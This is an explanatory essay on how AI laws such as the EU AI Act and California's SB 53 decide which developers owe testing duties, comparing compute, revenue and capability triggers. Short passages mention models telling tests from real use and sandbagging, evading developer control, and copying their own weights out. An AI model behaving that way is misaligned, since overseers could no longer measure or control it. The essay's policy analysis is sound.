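# Scaling AI testing duties with model capability rather than developer size

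## What a testing duty is and how a law decides who owes it

A testing duty is a legal obligation to evaluate an artificial intelligence model for dangerous capabilities or failures, or to publish how the developer does this. It applies to general-purpose models, the large neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most advanced of these models. Each law has to specify which developers it covers, because many organisations build or adapt AI models but few of those models could cause large-scale harm.

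A trigger is the condition that brings a developer or a model under a duty. Legislators have based triggers on the amount of computation used in training, on the developer's spending or revenue and, more rarely, on what the model can do. These measures can give different results for the same developer, such as a small company that builds a capable model or a rich one that builds a harmless model.

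### What the tests look for

California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

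For weapons, evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much further a would-be attacker gets with the model than without it. They can ask the model expert-level questions, which takes little effort, or compare people who work with the model against people who work without it, which is slow but closer to the real worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

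Cyber tests set a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Defenders want the same ability, so a high score is not necessarily bad, but the ability has grown quickly, and Casper and colleagues put the rise in real vulnerabilities found in some critical software at over 1,000%. Tests for loss of control check for abilities and tendencies that would let a system escape human oversight. These measurements are unreliable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and a model that does so may understate its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

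### Why open release cannot be undone

Most leading models stay on their developer's servers and users send requests to them, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Researchers and poorer organisations gain a great deal from such releases. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these models as having "no undo button". Users can also strip out the safeguards with relatively little effort, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine.

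The law cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model. The European Commission can make a provider recall a model from the market, but that order does not delete copies on other people's computers. A bad test result can therefore change the outcome only if it comes before release.

The test also has to be harsher, because an evaluator learns little from checking that the model refuses dangerous requests if the next user can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues therefore call for worst-case testing, in which evaluators deliberately retrain the model for harm and measure what it can then do. They say the safeguard hardest to remove after release is careful filtering of the training data. A developer has to do that before training starts, so it helps to know early that a model will come under scrutiny. Casper and colleagues also estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier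 by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a model protected by a company's safeguards could be available in a freely downloadable model within about a year.

### The duty and the trigger

A law on AI testing has to set what developers must do and what triggers the duty, which determines which developers owe it. Legislators can make these two decisions independently. The same trigger can require a short notification form or months of expert evaluation, so someone can object to one decision without objecting to the other.

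Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a direct duty to test on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Recital 114 adds that they should do this in particular before first placing a model on the market, using internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

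California's SB 53 imposes a testing duty less directly, by holding large developers to their own promises rather than ordering them to run a given test. A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten required topics, including how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then comply with that framework. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer whose framework promises little testing would therefore owe little, though the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

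There is a case for this indirect approach. In an early summary of workshops on regulating frontier AI, Toner and Fist thought it premature to write specific tests into law while experts had not agreed on which to use. They suggested that developers first report the assessments they already run, and that regulators turn the good ones into requirements over time. The weakness is that, until regulators do so, each company largely assesses itself.

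### Compute, money and capability

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in American law. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under labour law.

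AI laws usually set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) calls this the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, and gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Legislators care about how dangerous a model is, but that is hard to measure, so they use compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure.

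Other triggers measure the developer's size in money, either training spending or company revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of $100 million in training spending. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold in addition to a compute threshold. Revenue and headcount thresholds are usually meant to spare firms that lack the staff to comply.

A capability trigger depends on what the model does in tests, for instance how well it finds software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on a laboratory measurement of the hazard, regardless of the manufacturer's size. They also discuss triggers based on impact, such as the number of users. These can cover a model that much of the economy depends on, but nobody can measure a model's impact until it is in use.

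### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. These laws use the total number of operations, not the number per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

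A developer can estimate the total for a language model from two numbers. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the standard approximation, here with N for the parameters:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction and about four more while the training procedure calculates how to correct the error. The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the active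 parameters.

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of the California one. With the same data, the model would need roughly 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% error margin, and adding 30% to this model's estimate gives 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold.

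A developer can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One language model in the Commission's examples used 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method matters for enforcement because a data-centre operator can check the figures without seeing the model or its training data.

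### What a good trigger needs

A trigger should track risk, and compute does so only indirectly. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so the one between compute and risk is looser still. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Measured capability is more closely related to risk, though harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Revenue tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance rather than any property of the model.

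A developer should also be able to find out before release, and preferably before training, whether the duty applies. Compute and revenue triggers allow this, because companies budget for compute in advance and already know last year's revenue. A capability trigger depends on test results, which don't exist until there is a model, so someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

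Checking who is covered also takes effort, especially for outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and very many did nothing as a result. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, but they must first agree on which test to trust. California's legislature wrote these practical concerns into SB 53, which requires the officials who review its definitions each year to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

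Lastly, a trigger should be hard to game, and sources differ on whether compute is. Heim and Koessler argue that it is, because a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to lower without losing much real ability. Toner and Fist expect developers to find creative ways of accounting for compute, much as people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Both can be right, because vague rules on what to count would let a developer report less compute without training a weaker model.

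### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold based on a proxy will misclassify some models. A rule is overinclusive when it covers harmless models and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the 70-billion-parameter model above turned out to be dangerous, the EU's compute threshold would have missed it. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered it, along with every harmless model of similar size. To reduce both errors at once, a legislator needs a quantity that tracks risk more closely, but such quantities tend to be expensive to measure or available only late.

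How much each error matters depends on the duty attached. If crossing the threshold means filling in a form, including a harmless model is a nuisance, but if it means months of expert testing, the same mistake could put a small developer out of business. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude proxies should trigger inexpensive, provisional duties. They would use compute as an "initial filter" to select models for evaluation, then base the required safeguards on the results. Toner and Fist describe two ways to correct the filter's mistakes. A law can set a narrow threshold and use other criteria to add models it missed, or set a broad one and let developers show that they deserve an exemption.

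Testing an open-weight model unnecessarily costs money and delays its release, but the developer can still publish it afterwards, whereas a dangerous one released without testing stays in circulation permanently. This is a reason to accept more false alarms for open-weight models than for hosted ones, at least while the people who release them can afford the testing.

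## The EU rule: a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act places its direct testing duty on the provider of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act classifies models by their capabilities and treats training compute above 10^25 FLOP only as evidence of them. In practice the compute threshold matters most, because it is the main measurable condition that obliges a provider to notify the Commission.

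### Two routes to classification

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it, because it performs a narrow set of tasks.

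Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) gives two routes into the systemic-risk class. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

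Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, one of the grounds for classifying it as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not presume that models below that figure lack such capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall into the systemic-risk class as soon as it matched the leading models. On the European Commission's reading, however, its provider would have no duty to report it, because only compute triggers notification until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. Such a model therefore comes under supervision only if the provider reports it voluntarily or the Commission notices it.

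### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52 of the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before a large training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because later training of the same model adds to the total.

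The EU's notice therefore comes early but gives the regulator little information about risk. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. At that point there is no model to test. The study recommends further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

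A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them, along with details such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to reduce risk, so a highly capable model is still classified as having systemic risk even if it is well protected. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Even after the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

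The standard for an exception changes as AI advances, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP had a weak case when the leading models were not far above it, but its case improves as that gap widens. Rebuttal can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time, and each provider has to prepare a case and wait for a decision.

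If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection.

### What counts towards the total

The threshold in Article 51 applies to "cumulative" compute, so providers need to know which computations to add up. Recital 111 includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run, which gives a model its general abilities), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

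| Activity | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other post-training | Yes | It directly changes the model's parameters |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to select the best samples |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | It contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
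| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No | None given |

These rules can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. Take the 70-billion-parameter model whose training came to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and suppose that one trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens were synthetic. The developer had a 400-billion-parameter model write five trillion tokens and kept the best fifth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the whole batch cost:

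2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

That brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer had to count only the compute used to generate the trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total would stay at 6.3 × 10^24.

The exception for distillation is the most contentious. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and much of the stronger model's ability carries over. Under the Commission's rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs, if they are private, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count both. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, a figure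 that left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model it learned from. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that a rule with the same gap encourages developers to move compute into exempt activities. They would also count discarded versions and repeated rounds of training. They agree with the Commission that safety tests should be left out, because testing more shouldn't bring a developer closer to regulation.

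Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which is less than the Commission counts. This is partly because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and partly because downstream developers fine-tune models so often that constant recounting would be a burden. They also argued in 2024 that fine-tuning made little difference because it usually used only around 1% as much compute as pre-training. That last reason is now weaker, since by 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, were citing an estimate that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training. The Commission's broader count follows Recital 111 and is also the safer choice if post-training's share of compute keeps growing.

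### What the provider then owes

Article 55 requires the evaluations and adversarial testing described earlier. It also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

Providers must assess risk continuously throughout a model's life cycle, including after release, and more thoroughly before key decisions. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one life cycle. The measures must be proportionate to the risks. Reportable incidents include those that lead to deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, as well as serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of its developer's systems.

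These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering risk reduction or a recall, and imposing fines. It has said it will allow for the immaturity of outside evaluation, since evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

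### Company size

Articles 51 and 52 set no conditions on the provider's revenue, staff or funding. A provider can be a company, a public body or an individual anywhere in the world who makes a model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A ten-person start-up with a model trained using 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the same four duties as Google.

Under Recital 109 of the Act, compliance should take account of a provider's size, with simplified methods for small and medium-sized firms. The recital guides interpretation but does not exempt any provider. The European Commission also promised particular consideration for providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which would help most start-ups and, equally, a large company new to the field.

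The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, did little to change this. It leaves Articles 51, 52 and 55 as they were. It does reduce documentation and quality management requirements for small and mid-sized firms, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on use, such as AI in recruitment.

The maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a small firm than for a large one. A fine on a provider of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to firms with a turnover below €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €30 million could in principle be fined half its turnover. The Omnibus requires authorities to use the lower of the two limits for small mid-cap firms, but only for fines under Article 99, and fines on model providers fall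 under Article 101.

The cost of exceeding the threshold is the main protection for small firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. They assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler gave the original full statement of the case for compute as an initial filter, with evaluation results then deciding the safeguards. The argument has five premises:

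1. Some general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and regulators cannot examine every model closely.
2. The metric that selects models for examination has to be easy to measure and available early, preferably before training.
3. Compute meets that condition, and it tracks capability well enough that models below a sensible threshold are very unlikely to cause such harm.
4. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger better, but they are too difficult, or come too late, to use on every model.
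5. The cruder the metric, the cheaper and less final the duties attached to it should be.

Regulators commonly screen in two stages. Heim and Koessler point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Regulators use the user count to select platforms for closer scrutiny, without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly 45 million users.

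Compute may be harder to check than claimed, because Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators legal access to cloud companies' usage records. They suggest that providers report two estimates of compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and data, and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Identifying such models requires measuring their capability, so the compute filter would still depend on some testing.

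The argument depends mostly on the premise that models below the threshold are very unlikely to be dangerous. Evaluation can clear a harmless model that the threshold catches, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no evaluation. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed, but only if officials or the expert panel learn about it. For an open-weight model, they would need to learn about it before release, because a recall afterwards would be of little use.

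The EU may also depart from the premise that duties triggered by compute should be cheap and provisional. Heim and Koessler judge the Act largely consistent with their proposal, since it mostly requires providers to notify the Commission, evaluate their models and assess risks. They also allow for some precautionary safeguards, as long as developers can drop those that prove unnecessary. But state-of-the-art evaluation and strong security are expensive, and a provider that thinks its model is harmless must still provide both until the Commission agrees. The EU therefore attaches heavier duties to a crude proxy than a simple filter would need, so developers near the threshold have a reasonable complaint.

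### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists 22 more that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the total is now higher. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two such models a month in 2024. These developers include companies much smaller than Google or OpenAI, such as Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States.

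The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, the developers disclosed too little, so the researchers inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. The developer usually knows the real figure, so the rule can work well for honest providers but still be hard to enforce against others.

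The number of covered models grows quickly because the threshold is fixed while training runs get larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run in one year is about a twentieth of the largest run two years later and about a hundredth after three. Few developers train models near the maximum and many more train smaller ones, so each year the threshold covers more of the developers who train below the maximum.

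*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Even its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gives about 10 and 61 for the same dates, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80 and 528. These forecasts are not independent, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* relies mainly on Epoch's data. They leave out many models that Epoch does not class as notable, and Epoch counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

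### The dispute over raising it

Article 51(3) directs the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, since more developers, including poorer ones, can afford to exceed it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of machine-learning computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, their $7 million training run would cost under $2 million about four years later.

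The study by Erben and colleagues, one of six that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the present figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also want reviews twice a year. These are the researchers' own views and do not bind the Commission.

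Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator should raise it as the leading models grow if the aim is early warning of what the newest models can do, but lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising it. But a model's power to do harm does not depend on its rank. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after twenty better models have come out, unless society has improved its defences in the meantime.

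A fixed threshold of 10^26 would also not serve the researchers' aim for long. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The higher threshold would probably have covered too few models in mid-2025. On Epoch's median projection, it would cover about 30 by the start of 2027, which is already too many. Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 in mid-2025 and would have covered six of the 25 models. But a company could not tell from its own plans whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors had trained.

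Governments have pressed for a higher threshold mainly for economic reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch estimates that Mistral's two listed models were trained with 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would free both from the presumption. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher prominent in warning of the technology's dangers, also supported revising the figure, so support for an update is not limited to those who want less regulation.

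The Commission planned to brief member states on the question in September 2025. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Union's Omnibus did not change the threshold in July 2026, and it kept the Commission's power to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

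## How closely training compute tracks what a model can do

Using compute as a first filter only works if models below the threshold are very unlikely to be dangerous. That assumption is reasonable while training methods stay the same, because more compute then produces a more capable model. But methods change constantly, and better algorithms, distillation from a stronger model, reinforcement learning after pre-training, or extra computation while answering can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests.

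### Better algorithms

To measure how fast algorithms improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a single scale of capability. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, once the leading models score close to 100%. They took 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this formula to them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the formula can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

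The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

A model's capability rises with training compute, but it also depends on the quality of the algorithms and data. A compute threshold is based only on compute, so it becomes a less accurate guide to capability as that quality varies between developers or rises over time.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's open-weight models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then calculated b for the most capable models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

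exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold improvement a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from no improvement to 50-fold. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. They also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

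Algorithmic progress used to be slower, at least in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year.

### How long a threshold lasts

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the time for a tenfold drop in the compute needed is:

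12 × ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 15.4 months

A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would therefore need less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Other estimates of efficiency give very different times.

| Annual efficiency gain | Basis | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 53 months |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 20 months |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 15 months |
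| 9-fold | Models with the best algorithms | 13 months |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 9 months |
| 50-fold | Top of the range | 7 months |

California's governor signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in September 2025. Under the central estimate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the time of signing by using about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic now recommends for large developers.

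Leading developers won't necessarily use less compute, since they can use better algorithms to build stronger models. The calculation matters more for the developers who follow them, who benefit only once they learn the new methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so a small developer may have to wait longer than 15 months to benefit.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,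 2026) thinks efficiency gains, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

This evidence does not yet justify raising the sixfold estimate. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so part of the improvement could come from better training on code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), progress on measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much.

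### Distillation

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because some of a distilled model's ability comes from compute spent on another model. Distillation can therefore reduce the compute a developer needs by more than the sixfold estimate suggests.

In its 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% when the researchers instead fine-tuned the original version on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1.

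The fine-tuning needed very little compute. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would take:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba trained the starting model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One pass of fine-tuning would add less than 0.1% to that. The EU's exception for distillation leaves out the compute used to train R1.

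Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, and someone must first use the compute needed to train that model. A dangerous ability would therefore usually appear first in a model trained with more compute than the copy. This gives regulators some warning, but it doesn't make the distilled copy safe, particularly if its weights are open.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as solving math problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers do this after pre-training, and it has become a major source of new abilities.

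Pre-training loss helps to show how much reinforcement learning contributes to capability, because the loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137, so ranking models by pre-training loss can put them in the wrong order.

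The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough size for these gains. On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3, at its high setting, has 2.51. To get the same gain from training compute alone, a developer would need about 80 times as much compute (exp(0.74 / 0.168)). The lowest and highest values of k give a range of 40 to almost 500 times. Some of the gain also comes from o3's longer reasoning before it answers.

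Reinforcement learning may also explain a broader acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Both the EU and California count compute used after the original training run. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 from the law firm Orrick, explains that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. So a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But the law counts all operations equally, even though one used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one used for further pre-training.

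### Computation while the model answers

A reasoning model can improve its results without any change to its parameters by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. When the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

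Generating a chain of reasoning takes very little compute compared with training a model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce one. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long would take about 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or roughly two billionths of the compute used to train the model. A user can therefore apply a hundred times more reasoning to one hard problem and still use far less compute than a training run.

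The EU and California leave the computation used to run a model out of the total. Including it would be hard, because the developer doesn't know at release how much each user will use. This uncertainty also affects capability tests, because an evaluator who uses little computation may conclude that a model cannot do something that a user with more computation could get it to do.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

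Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently outsiders had to guess how far the leading models had departed from the older relationship between compute and capability. Anthropic published some information on 4 December 2026, as part of a discussion about slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pre-training loss, and pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

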